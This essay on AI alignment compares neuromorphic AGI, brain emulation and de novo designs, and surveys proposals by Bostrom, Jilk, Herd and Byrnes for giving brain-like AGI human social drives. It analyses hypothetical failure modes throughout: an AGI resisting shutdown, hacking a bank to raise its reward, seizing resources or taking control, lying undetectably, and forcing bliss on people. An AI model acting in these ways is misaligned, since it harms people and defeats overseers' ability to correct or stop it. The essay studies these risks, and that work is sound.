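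1. An AGI could come to have goals that suit people in two ways. Its builders could choose the goals and install them, or the AGI could inherit them from a particular human being.
2. Builders who want to install chosen goals, and to prove that the system will keep to them, need to understand the system well.
3. Neuromorphic AGI could work before its builders fully understood it, because they would have copied parts of the design. It would also be messier than a design worked out from first principles.
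4. Builders would therefore find it harder to give chosen goals to neuromorphic AGI than to de novo AGI.
5. An emulated brain might be messier still, but a faithful emulation of a compassionate person would already be compassionate.
6. Neuromorphic AGI would copy too little of any person to inherit that person's values.
7. So neuromorphic AGI would have neither the clean design that helps with de novo AGI nor the human values that come with an emulation.

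Bostrom compared copying the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers, which requires less understanding than working them out. He wanted the developers of the first human-level AI to know what they were doing, and ideally to prove theorems about how the system would behave as it became more intelligent.

### The J-curve

Eth drew the argument as a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain, with de novo AGI at the left, emulation at the right and neuromorphic AGI in between. Two effects shape the curve. As a system becomes more like a brain, it becomes messier and so harder to align with whatever values its builders choose, which steadily lowers safety from left to right. But a system very like a human brain already contains human values, which raises safety towards the right-hand end. Together, these effects produce a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls at first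 and then rises above its starting level.

The graph contains no data, and whether it dips depends on how early the human values appear. In an invented example, de novo AGI scores 6 for safety, messiness subtracts 1.5 points halfway along and 3 at the far end, and a complete set of human values adds 5. A full emulation then scores 6 − 3 + 5 = 8. If a system halfway along has none of the values, it scores 4.5, and the curve dips. If it has half of them, it scores 6 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 7, and the curve could rise all the way. Jilk and his co-authors think a few copied social drives would provide much of the benefit of human values, which would put neuromorphic AGI closer to 7 than to 4.5.

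Bostrom wrote in the article that emulation would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before it was good enough to preserve someone's beliefs, desires and personality. Some evidence supports this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on whether emulation could make AI safer, points out that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes can alter mood, memory and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be like someone on a long course of drugs, recognisable but changed. This suggests that intelligence survives rough copying better than character does. The evidence is only suggestive, though, since antidepressants also change brain chemistry and most people who take them remain as decent as before.

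The right-hand end of the curve has problems too. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists Bostrom's own doubts: an emulation might be good enough to do useful work but not to keep its original's values, and humans are often not very nice anyway. According to *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, emulations also become neuromorphic entities once people have improved and changed them enough. If so, making an emulated person cleverer moves it back towards the dip.

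### Aiming for emulation and missing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave two reasons for caution about funding emulation research, even if a faithful emulation would be the safest kind of AGI. First, the research might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Second, if emulation succeeded and went safely, somebody would probably still build de novo AGI, which he thought would ultimately be more powerful. Humanity would then have to get through two dangerous transitions, rather than the one it would face if de novo AGI came first.

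Some invented numbers show how these worries combine. Let the risk of catastrophe be 30% if de novo AGI comes first. If emulation comes first, let the risk be 10% at that step and, if all goes well, 20% at the later step to de novo AGI. The total for emulation is

10% + 90% × 20% = 28%

So emulation is slightly safer, provided that people who aim for it get it. Now suppose there is an even chance that the work spills over into neuromorphic AGI first, which carries a 50% risk. The total becomes

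½ × 28% + ½ × 50% = 39%

Aiming for the safest kind of AGI has become clearly worse than going straight for de novo AGI.

The number that decides the ranking is the chance of spillover. Call it p, and let D, E and N be the risks when de novo AGI, emulation or neuromorphic AGI comes first. Emulation research is the safer choice only if

p < (D − E) / (N − E) = (30 − 28) / (50 − 28) = 1/11

or about 9%. The threshold is so low because emulation started only two points ahead. Making the later step safer would raise it, but not by enough to rescue an even chance of spillover. If the later step carried no risk at all, emulation would cost 10%, and the average of 10% and 50% is 30%, which only ties with de novo AGI.

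The calculation leaves out the possibility that neuromorphic AGI arrives first regardless of what emulation researchers do. Flourish, for instance, is deliberately looking for the brain's learning algorithm. A decision about funding emulation research should depend on how much that research would raise the chance of neuromorphic AGI arriving first.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, broadens the spillover argument. An emulation requires many things, including scans, models of each kind of neuron and rules for how connections change, and scientists will get some of these long before the rest. Each partial success could be useful to companies building AI, which are better at finding uses for it than brain researchers are. The post therefore concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that only complete success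 would be very good. Bostrom's version of the argument depended on somebody building a neuromorphic AGI, whereas this one only requires a piece of the brain's method to end up in the next ordinary AI system.

The author also considers three ways to avoid the problem. A research group could keep its results secret until it had a complete emulation, but the project would take many years and many people, and something would probably leak. The group could use machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge of neurons, but the resulting mind might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, because it would be learning by inhuman rules. Or the group could leave out learning altogether, and with it the most dangerous knowledge. The author thinks the resulting mind would be accurate for perhaps a minute and about as useful as the LLMs we already have.

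History supports this argument less than one might expect. The author's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and the author suggests this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of current AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, so by this estimate, spending another $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by less than a day, or by four days on the memo's high estimate.

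That is a sensible way to think about one more grant for average neuroscience, but the worry is about a project that has nearly succeeded. A team with a working model of how the cortex learns could pass on knowledge that no past neuroscientist had. The estimate and the worry could both be right. An even chance of spillover is far too high for a small project that maps a few more circuits, and may be too low for one that comes close to emulating a person.

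### Eth's case for emulation anyway

Eth accepts that neuromorphic AGI is the worst option, and that pushing for emulation would be a mistake if it made neuromorphic AGI more likely to come first. Otherwise, he would prefer emulation to de novo AGI, even though a second transition would follow.

Part of Eth's case is that a bad emulation would be much less dangerous than a bad de novo AGI. The first emulation would be about as clever as a person, and none of the 7 billion people alive when he wrote had taken over the world. The first de novo AGI might be far more capable than anyone alive. An emulation would also struggle to improve itself quickly, because the brain's architecture is messy. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial people, so they could screen emulations in ways that wouldn't work on a de novo AGI. And brains tolerate small faults, so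 a minor error in the copy might do little harm. For these reasons, Eth thinks people would probably have time to stop a dangerous emulation.

He also expects emulated people to make the later step safer. If the public had a say in whom to emulate, it would probably choose people who were more ethical than average. With enough hardware, the emulations could think much faster than other people and work on alignment. They might also supply far more examples and feedback for training a de novo AGI in human values. Eth takes some encouragement from *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson predicts that emulated workers would be more patient, law-abiding and careful than most people today. But the book also describes a fiercely competitive economy that selects emulations for profit, and Eth concedes that firms in it might neglect safety.

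These two parts of the case rely on conflicting assumptions about how fast emulations think. The comparison with 7 billion ordinary people is reassuring only if emulations think at roughly human speed, but the emulated safety researchers are useful mainly because they think much faster. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically run a thousand times faster than a brain. At that speed, they would experience a thousand years for everyone else's one, so they would not be much like the existing 7 billion people.

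Early emulations would probably be slow. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that price, an emulated person would be easy to switch off but would contribute less to alignment research than human researchers hired for the same money.

The larger difficulty is time. The memo quotes Max Schons, who worked on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, as guessing that the first human brain emulation might come in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. According to the report, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on the problem. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. On those timelines, building emulations first would require governments to hold back other kinds of AI for a long time.

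### Which tools would help?

Eth proposes speeding up the development of one tool, the nanoscale neural probe. Large numbers of these tiny devices would sit inside a living brain and record what happens within individual synapses. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. Electron microscopes have the resolution but need dead tissue, and MRI scanners work on living people but are far too coarse. Researchers who only want the brain's general principles could manage without this detail, so probes should help emulation more than neuromorphic AGI.

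Probes would still help neuromorphic AGI to some extent, and Eth responds to this concern by comparing when each kind of AGI might arrive. He expects emulation and neuromorphic AGI to arrive fairly close together because they depend on similar research, while de novo AGI could come much earlier or much later. Suppose, again with invented dates, that neuromorphic AGI is due in 2050 and emulation in 2052, and that de novo AGI is equally likely to come in 2040 or 2070. Neuromorphic AGI then has an even chance of being first. If probes bring emulation forward six years to 2046, and neuromorphic AGI forward three years to 2047, emulation arrives before neuromorphic AGI, which can no longer be first whether de novo AGI comes in 2040 or 2070.

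This works only because emulation was two years behind. If it had been ten years behind, neuromorphic AGI would still have come first, and the probes would have brought it three years sooner. A longer gap seems more likely because an emulation needs much more detail.

Choosing probes raises another problem. Devices that record changes in living synapses might reveal how the cortex learns, which a wiring diagram can't. That could make them the most useful instruments for a neuromorphic project.

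In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes favours nearly the opposite tool, mapping the wiring of whole brains, though he agrees that a project to emulate whole people would probably do harm. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that small laboratory studies have already revealed most of what a whole-brain map could show about it. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, and a map would show which groups to study first.

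Byrnes wants that knowledge because he thinks innate drives matter for making an AGI kind but hardly matter for making it clever. The post's author replied that many people have justified risky AI research by promising little harm and a large gain in safety, usually with bad results. Byrnes thinks people have to judge each such argument on its merits. His seems better than most because it concerns something companies have little reason to discover for themselves. But it depends on the cortex and the drives being separate enough that someone can study one without revealing how the other works.

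### What could anyone prove about an AGI?

Bostrom's ranking depends on the assumption that a clean design is easier to make safe, in part because its builders could prove things about it. Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly dispute this in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They argue that nobody could fully verify any AGI that acts in the real world, because the world is too unpredictable and no computation can establish in advance that every action the system might take is acceptable. If full proof is impossible for every kind of AGI, its absence doesn't count against neuromorphic AGI in particular.

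Verifying a program means proving that it meets a written specification. Software could verify the Riemann proof because mathematicians can state the hypothesis exactly, but nobody has stated exactly what it means to do no harm. Eth makes a similar point about de novo AGI, whose builders would have to find some way to specify fairness or happiness before they could build either into the system.

If a robot handed out medicine in a hospital, engineers could prove that its program never releases more than the prescribed dose, as long as the scales work. They couldn't prove that the doctor prescribed the right drug, that nobody switched the bottles, or that the patient told the truth about an allergy. An AGI with a wider job would face many more such unknowns, and would sometimes invent actions that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

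The example supports what Jilk and his co-authors say about complete verification, but it also shows that a partial proof is worth having. Their argument rules out proving an AGI safe, but a clean design still has some smaller advantages. Its builders might be able to show, for instance, that a particular part stores the system's goals and that nothing else can change them. That would be hard to show for a network whose goals emerge from learning.

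Some of those smaller advantages are also available without a clean design. The hospital could put a simple, verified dose limiter between the medicine cabinet and any robot, including one with a copied brain. This only works for dangers someone can specify, but the same is true of a proof about the robot itself.

Jilk and his co-authors go further and suggest that neuromorphic AGI may be easier to assess, since researchers could compare it with people. They know roughly how frightened or resentful people behave, and could look for similar signs in the machine. But the comparison helps only if the machine's motives are similar enough to human ones. If a system learned as humans do but had none of the human reasons for caring about anyone, a psychiatrist's experience with people might be misleading.

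### A ranking without LLMs

In 2014 it was reasonable to contrast a messy copy of the brain with a clean mathematical design, but the leading developers of 2026 are building neither. They train LLMs whose billions of weights nobody designed, then adjust them until they behave acceptably. Eth counted AGI that grew out of machine learning as de novo, so an LLM would sit at the left of his graph, where designs are supposed to be tidy. An LLM isn't copied from a brain, but it has the messiness that Eth attributed to brains when he drew the line sloping down.

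Bostrom's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. In The Conversation he also discussed a brute-force route, in which developers use huge amounts of computing power instead of insight. As with neuromorphic AI, he objected that developers might get it to work without fully knowing what they had made. His example was evolutionary search, but the description fits the training of LLMs well. On this reading, the industry took a route he had already grouped with neuromorphic AI.

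This changes the calculation with invented numbers. If LLM-based de novo AGI carried the same 50% risk as neuromorphic AGI, then D would equal N, and the threshold for p would rise from 1/11 to 1. Spillover would no longer be a reason to avoid emulation research, because neuromorphic AGI would be no worse than the alternative. Research that sped up both would still leave less time to prepare, so this change weakens the 2026 version of the argument less than it weakens Bostrom's.

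LLMs also complicate the claim that human values come only from copying a human. Their training text includes much of what people have written about right and wrong, and the memo's author thinks they already contain a rich model of human values. Having such a model doesn't solve alignment, because an LLM that can predict what a kind person would do may still not be disposed to do it. But on Eth's graph, a system so unlike a brain should have gained nothing from the upward curve.

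Developers have spent years testing LLMs, seeing them fail and trying to correct them, on a scale that no neuromorphic system has come near. That is a good reason to be more wary of an unfamiliar neuromorphic AGI than of a familiar kind of LLM, but it would apply equally to any new design and would weaken as people gained experience with it. Bostrom made the stronger claim that copying the brain was worse in principle. His argument held when the alternative was the mathematical design he hoped for, and it still would if anyone were close to building one. An argument that copying the brain is worse in principle than building LLMs has to rest on the motives a copied brain would have.

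## Would a machine modelled on the brain have human motives?

David Jilk, Seth Herd and their two co-authors thought that a machine built by copying human cognition would have motives people could recognise. Its makers could then predict a good deal about its behaviour by asking how a person would behave. Many AI researchers distrust this kind of reasoning. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, complains that studies of AI safety assume any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Animals descend from ancestors that had to survive to reproduce. An AI system has no such history, so it could be like us but doesn't have to be. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, an essay on machine learning, also warns against relying too heavily on comparisons with human behaviour. A commenter replied there that AGI means an artificial system that thinks, and that humans are almost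 the only other things that think. That is a fair reason to expect such a system to learn somewhat as humans do, but not much reason to expect it to have the same motives.

Drexler's objection largely doesn't apply to the group's 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, because it concerns only machines whose makers have deliberately copied human thinking. If the software contains the mechanisms that produce human curiosity, then what psychologists know about curious people is evidence about the software, and more accurate copying makes that evidence stronger.

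Byrnes doubts that the copy will ever be close enough to a human for us to predict its motives from our own. In *Two paths forward*, a post in his series revised in January 2026, he points out that if an AGI fell within the human range in every respect, everything we know about humans would apply to it. But it probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, its makers will probably understand only part of the circuitry behind human social feelings, and it could have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a skull. Its makers would therefore need to know exactly how innate drives and experience combine to produce a person's moral feelings. Byrnes says explaining that would take a textbook that nobody has written yet.

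### Social drives, and rewards that fade

The 2017 paper makes three proposals for giving neuromorphic AGI good motives. One is to build in social drives, such as affiliation, caregiving and cooperation. These would work like hunger, which a baby feels long before it has any concept of food. Jilk and his co-authors expected social drives to make the system learn from people as well as care about them.

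Others have suggested particular drives to copy. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) recommends reverse-engineering the bond between mammals, starting with how the hormone oxytocin acts on the brain's reward circuit, in the hope of producing an AI with the temperament of a good-natured dog. *Sentience Quest* (2025), an open-source project, aims to give AI drives for survival, social bonding and curiosity. The survival drive seems a poor choice for a machine that people may need to switch off.

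Another of the 2017 proposals is satiation, which means that a reward fades once the system has had enough of it, as food does after a large meal. Suppose a machine gets its reward from making paperclips, and n is the number it has made. Two possible reward curves are

A(n) = n

B(n) = n / (n + 1,000)

On curve A, every paperclip is worth as much as the one before. On curve B, the first 9,000 paperclips bring a reward of 0.9, and 999,000 bring only 0.999. The machine can reliably make 9,000 in its workshop. It could also try to seize a steelworks, with a 10% chance of making 999,000 paperclips and a 90% chance that somebody switches it off before it makes any. On curve A, the steelworks is worth 10% × 999,000 = 99,900 on average and the workshop is worth 9,000, so the machine tries to seize the steelworks. On curve B, the steelworks is worth about 0.1 on average and the workshop is worth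 0.9, so the machine stays in the workshop.

This protection works only if the gamble is risky. Curve B never becomes completely flat, so a machine with more than about a 90% chance of success would still go for the steelworks. Its makers could give it no reward for any paperclips beyond 9,000. But the machine could never be certain that it had counted correctly or that nobody would take its paperclips away, so it might spend its time recounting them and posting guards.

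Satiation also wears off. A person who has eaten enough today will want to eat tomorrow, and may stockpile food or buy a farm to make sure they can. If the machine's reward resets to zero every morning, switching it off would deprive it of every future day's reward, which gives it a strong reason to resist. The goals it learns may also be harder to satisfy than its built-in drives, just as many well-fed people never feel they have enough money.

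Byrnes found a further problem in July 2026 while discussing a related proposal to make AIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on taking power. He imagined an AI that expects another company's system to destroy everyone, including itself. It could rebel, with a 50% chance of taking control and a 50% chance of disaster, or it could give people honest advice, with an X% chance that they take it and avert the disaster. If X is below 50, honest advice offers a smaller reward and a lower chance of getting it, so the AI does better by rebelling, however risk-averse it is. The commenter who had raised the proposal replied that honest work would be almost certain to reduce the danger. If so, a risk-averse AI would choose honest work, but making an AI risk-averse doesn't make its honest work more likely to succeed.

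### Raising it well

The third proposal in the 2017 paper is a good upbringing, with varied, friendly human company and plenty of moral examples. Jilk later made this the centre of his plan in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an essay he entered for a prize. He would educate and rear the AGI much like a child, in a supportive environment. He argues that parents and psychologists know a lot about how children develop, while nobody has comparable knowledge of an alien design. He wants the AGI's values to be like ours, changeable and impossible to reduce to a single formula, because a person who mercilessly pursues one goal reminds him of a sociopath.

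Jilk accepts that nobody could know in advance what such an AGI would want, any more than parents know what their children will want as adults. He hopes that one of its lasting goals would be to preserve humanity. He also expects it to take some control over human institutions, to protect itself and us from nuclear war and other disasters. Many people would count that as a failure of alignment, even if the AGI meant well.

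A loving home can't supply human motives by itself. Byrnes points out that people have lovingly raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth, and that this often ends in terrible injuries. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that children respond to kind parents because evolution built that response into them. An AI would respond the same way only if somebody had programmed it to, and a paperclip maximiser with loving parents would still maximise paperclips. This objection doesn't apply to the 2017 paper, which proposes installing the social drives first. Byrnes thinks a family upbringing would then probably work.

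Byrnes is less sure that such an upbringing would be practical. A computer might run a brain-like algorithm a thousand times faster than a brain, and so get through 20 years of experience in about a week. But 5,000 hours of live conversation would take 30 weeks, even if it went on day and night. The developers might need to repeat the training many times, and a rival who skipped the conversation would finish much sooner. It would help if several people talked to different copies at once and the developers merged what the copies had learned. Byrnes would also have the AGI learn mostly by watching people on video, perhaps with labels to show it whom to admire.

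Even if a brain-like AGI were raised well, the effects might not last, because it would keep learning after it left its makers' care. Byrnes compares it to a grown-up child who moves to a distant city and gradually settles into whatever habits suit her. In the long run, he expects its innate drives and its environment to matter more than its upbringing. But its childhood could still matter a lot if it did something irreversible while it was young, or edited its own code to make its early values permanent.

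### Intelligence without kindness

Jilk and his co-authors had a further reason to expect human-like motives. They doubted the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's idea that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals are independent. They argued that the drives of a neuromorphic AGI would probably be closely tied to how it thinks, because drives determine what the system pays attention to and therefore what it learns. For example, a child with no interest in people would have great trouble learning to talk.

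In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, including some that are physically possible to build. This is compatible with the 2017 paper, whose claim is about what copying a human would produce. The practical disagreement is over how many human drives a developer would have to copy to get human intelligence.

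Byrnes's short list of essential drives leaves out compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness. In *Two subsystems*, he supports this by describing a couple of high-functioning sociopaths he has known well. He says they understood language, science and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could also have answered quiz questions about honour and justice, but neither motivated them.

This is good evidence that an adult can be intelligent without ordinary kindness. It is weaker evidence that a mind could become intelligent with no social drives, since Byrnes's sociopaths were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, and that interest may have helped them learn. But his proposal already allows for such an interest, because a drive to attend to human speech needs little more than a detector for the sound of speech, which engineers can already make. An AGI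 could find people fascinating without caring what happens to them. So Byrnes may be right that intelligence doesn't depend on the social drives that make people safe to be around, even if Jilk and his co-authors are right that it depends on others.

An AGI also would not become kind just by thinking hard about ethics. Byrnes imagines telling someone that she should put pebbles in her ears. When she asks why, he says that her ears have no pebbles in them and should. No argument of this kind will persuade her unless it eventually appeals to something she already cares about. He thinks the same is true of arguments for treating people well, and that in humans the social drives provide the concern those arguments appeal to.

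He therefore expects the first brain-like AGIs to have "radically nonhuman" motives. Developers will copy the learning algorithm because it produces intelligence, and leave out compassion because nobody knows how it works and the system runs without it. They will then add a drive of their own choosing, such as a reward for increasing the balance of a bank account. That would work well while the system was weak, because it would learn to earn money by doing useful work. Once it became clever enough, it might find that hacking the bank was quicker. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it couldn't raise the balance while it was off.

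Jeff Hawkins is much less worried, because he thinks a copied cortex would have no more goals of its own than a map does. Byrnes agrees about the cortex, but replies that nobody plans to copy only the cortex, and that the danger depends on which drives the developers add.

### Herd's change of mind

In their 2018 chapter, Herd and colleagues still thought that human motivation was the easier and safer model to follow. Their example was a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it. If she loses her faith, she will often go on helping, because helping has become rewarding in itself. An AGI with one fixed goal has no such protection when its understanding of the world changes. Herd and colleagues also recognised that a system whose goals can spread in this way can acquire bad ones. It might rewire itself to feel constant reward, as a drug user does, and then remove anyone who could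 interfere.

They still judged that most people, given almost unlimited power, would probably use it to make others much better off. Herd has since written that he no longer thinks the 2017 paper's approach is adequate for aligning AGI, even AGI that is fairly human-like. He argues that such a system probably won't have human social instincts because they are hard to reverse-engineer, and cites Byrnes's long and rather solitary attempt as evidence. He also argues that people behave well largely because of the society around them, and that an AGI would not be in the same position.

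Herd supports the second reason with the history of slavery and genocide. Psychopaths may help start these atrocities, but ordinary people take part too. Some persuade themselves that the victims aren't human or that the victims started it, which lets them go on thinking well of themselves. Others know better but keep quiet because they fear for their families. If people with normal social instincts can do this, copying those instincts into a far more powerful machine doesn't guarantee safety.

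A commenter on Jilk's essay worried that an AGI's mind could be very close to human and still have paranoid delusions, which it would produce millions of times faster than a person. A human research team can ask a deluded colleague to leave and can stop any one member from seizing power, but nobody may be able to do the same to the AGI. The developers would therefore have to copy an unusually sane and decent person.

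Herd's first reason is a gap in neuroscience, which research might fill. The second would still apply even if neuroscientists understood the social drives perfectly, and developers would then have to change the drives as well as copy them.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has worked for years on filling the gap. Brain-like AGI would have a reward function, code that its programmers could write however they liked, and he thinks this is the best place to influence what the AGI wants. He has called for a field of "reward function design" to work out which rewards would lead to which motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he imagines that someone has copied the cortex's abilities but has so far produced only a ruthless machine, and asks him what reward function to write instead.

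His answer starts from two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case where the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want their friends to like them, admire them and give them credit, and it grows into pride and a concern for social rules. He thinks the same brain circuits produce both drives.

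Any such circuit has to solve a problem that came up with debt, which is that the hypothalamus has no concepts of friends or feelings. Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch he published in 2024. In outline, it works like this:

1. Inborn detectors respond to signs of another person, such as faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. Predictors learn to forecast this response, so that merely thinking about a person sets off a signal too.
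2. The brain learns which patterns of activity in the cortex go with its own feelings. When someone imagines that a friend is disappointed, part of the pattern for his own disappointment briefly appears, and the hypothalamus receives a forecast of disappointment.
3. Because the signal for "another person" is also present, the hypothalamus treats the feeling as someone else's. It then issues a reward or a penalty, which depends on whether that person counts as a friend or an enemy and on how strongly the thought of them excites him.

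A simplified formula for the last step is

reward = a × f × u

where u is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the strength of the excitement.

Suppose Tom has promised to help his friend Maya move house, but he goes to a café instead, and she sees him through the window. Let f = 1 and a = 2. Tom thinks of her carrying boxes alone, tired and sore, which gives u = −2 and a Sympathy Reward of −4. He would have felt this even if she had believed he was ill in bed. Then he sees her face and realises that she is thinking about him and finds the thought unpleasant. This gives u = −3 and a further −6 from Approval Reward.

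Tom's brain learns from both penalties. The next time he considers breaking a promise, he may imagine Maya's face and feel bad before he does anything. In time he may think of himself as someone who keeps his word, and feel proud of it even when nobody is there. But the same penalties could teach him worse lessons. Approval Reward might teach him to choose a café on another street. Anything that cheered Maya up would satisfy Sympathy Reward, including a strong drug.

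With an enemy, f is negative and the rewards change sign, so Tom would enjoy seeing the enemy suffer and would want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave spite out of an AGI by keeping f positive, and he thinks such a machine could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But if people understand a feeling partly by briefly having it, a machine that can't feel spite may misread people who do. Byrnes suggests it might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

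The biological evidence for this scheme is limited. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus control the friendly and hostile drives, and that others control play, loneliness, love and so on. For loneliness, he cites a mouse study by Liu and colleagues (2025). It found one group of hypothalamic neurons that becomes active while a mouse is isolated and makes it seek company, and another that becomes active when it rejoins other mice and signals that it has had enough. So at least one social drive seems to depend on particular cells in the hypothalamus, and it fades once satisfied, much as Jilk and his co-authors wanted. But a mouse's wish for company is very different from sympathy or pride, and Byrnes himself calls his circuit "putative".

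Programmers wouldn't need to find the cells if they could produce the same effect in code. They would still have to locate the AGI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI form those concepts by watching people, then having programmers search its network for them. Videos might be enough for Sympathy Reward, but the people in a video aren't thinking about the viewer, so for Approval Reward the AGI would also have to talk with real people who could be pleased or displeased with it.

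### Bliss by force

Byrnes thinks an AGI with only Sympathy Reward would be ruthless, even though it might seem the safest choice. It would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible, without particularly caring what they had chosen for themselves. Once it had the power, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace us with what philosophers call hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Like any agent with a single long-term goal, it would benefit from acquiring resources and stopping people from interfering.

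Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. A person who cares what others think of him, and who takes pride in respecting their wishes, doesn't drug his friends for their own good. Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of the two together harder still. He discusses three ways the combination could fail, partly through an imagined debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

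### Who counts, and who is watching

The AGI might care about the wrong things. Its sympathy could cover too little, leaving it as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or too much, so that it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The limits of human sympathy are also uncertain. Some people care about bees and others don't, and reading an essay or making new friends can change their minds. People also avoid painful sympathy by finding reasons not to think about someone's suffering. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, statues in the Near East seemed alive to the adults who fed and dressed them.

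Engineers would have some advantages over evolution here. They could train detectors for human faces and voices and test them in advance, and Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people specifically, and about animals only because people do. But the detectors would also have to work in cases nobody had tested, and an AGI that could learn to look away from suffering, as people do, could bypass even a perfect detector.

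The second worry is that decency may depend on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes is unusually careful about honesty, and when he is tempted to say something false, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligent system might be able to tell lies that nobody could discover, and then it would never imagine being found out. It might even seek approval by brainwashing people into adoring it.

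His optimist replies that people also want to live up to the standards of those who can't catch them. Someone may try to act as Jesus would wish, or as a favourite cartoon character would, even though a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. Byrnes also reconsiders his own honesty. He dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. He seems to fear being dishonest or wrong, which would hurt his pride even in private.

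The pessimist answers that pride may need regular contact with other people to stay healthy, and that power tends to corrupt. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, particularly since Lee still depended on other people in a way that a superintelligence wouldn't. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly. His introspection supports the claim that pride is more than a fear of exposure, but we can't infer from it how he would behave after a century in which nobody could contradict him.

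### When goals outweigh virtues

The third worry is that a long-term goal might slowly erode the virtues meant to restrain it. An AGI that wanted universal bliss, and also wanted to respect social norms, might never break a norm but still shift the norms a little every year, until people accepted heroin as a way to achieve bliss. This could happen without the AGI planning it, since human culture has drifted a long way without anyone planning it.

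The optimist answers that the virtuous side of the AGI could plan ahead too. It would notice where its own behaviour was leading and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AGI could see the drift and stop it. The AGI might think of its life as a story, in which treating people well today and helping bring about a good future both make it the kind of character it wants to be. The pessimist thinks this is vague, because these aims will sometimes conflict and nothing guarantees which one the AGI would put first.

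The optimist then argues that an overwhelmingly strong Sympathy Reward would make the AGI force bliss on everyone and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so there should be a range of strengths in between at which it matters without overriding everything else. Byrnes accepts this but admits that nobody knows where the range is.

One difficulty with this argument is that the safe range for a motive's strength depends on how much the AGI can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AGI loses 50 points of pride if it forces bliss on people and gains 0.1 points of sympathy for each person it makes blissful. In a test with 100 people, it would gain 10 points and lose 50, so it would not force bliss on them. With 1,000 people, it would gain 100 points and still lose only 50, so it would. A strength that passes every test could therefore become dangerous as the AGI's power grows.

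Satiation would help here, because sympathy capped at 40 points could never outweigh the 50 points of pride. Human sympathy seems to have a limit like this, since few people feel a thousand times worse about a thousand strangers than about one. The drawback is that once its sympathy reached the limit, the AGI would be almost indifferent to further suffering, a fault people already criticize in each other.

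### Pride in getting things right

Because so much depends on what the AGI is proud of, Byrnes tries to work out where pride comes from. A man might become a proud wine expert because the friends he admires are impressed by wine experts. Or he might love wine, come to admire people who talk well about it, and then enjoy being one of them. Byrnes would rather rely on the second process. An AGI that learned its virtues by pleasing a particular person would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns that person's approval.

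Byrnes's favourite plan is therefore to give the AGI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. He hopes it would come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. It would study the dangers of AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He calls this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and is aware that it sounds a lot like him.

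The plan's advantage is that it uses a motive that works in at least some people when there is nobody to impress. But an honest AGI would still need some sympathy to care about the people it was informing, so all the difficulties of balance would return. Byrnes also isn't sure how the second process works in the brain. It might depend on people mistakenly assuming that others share their interests, and a very intelligent machine would soon correct that mistake. He leans towards a different explanation, in which the process would survive greater knowledge. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

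### Consciousness

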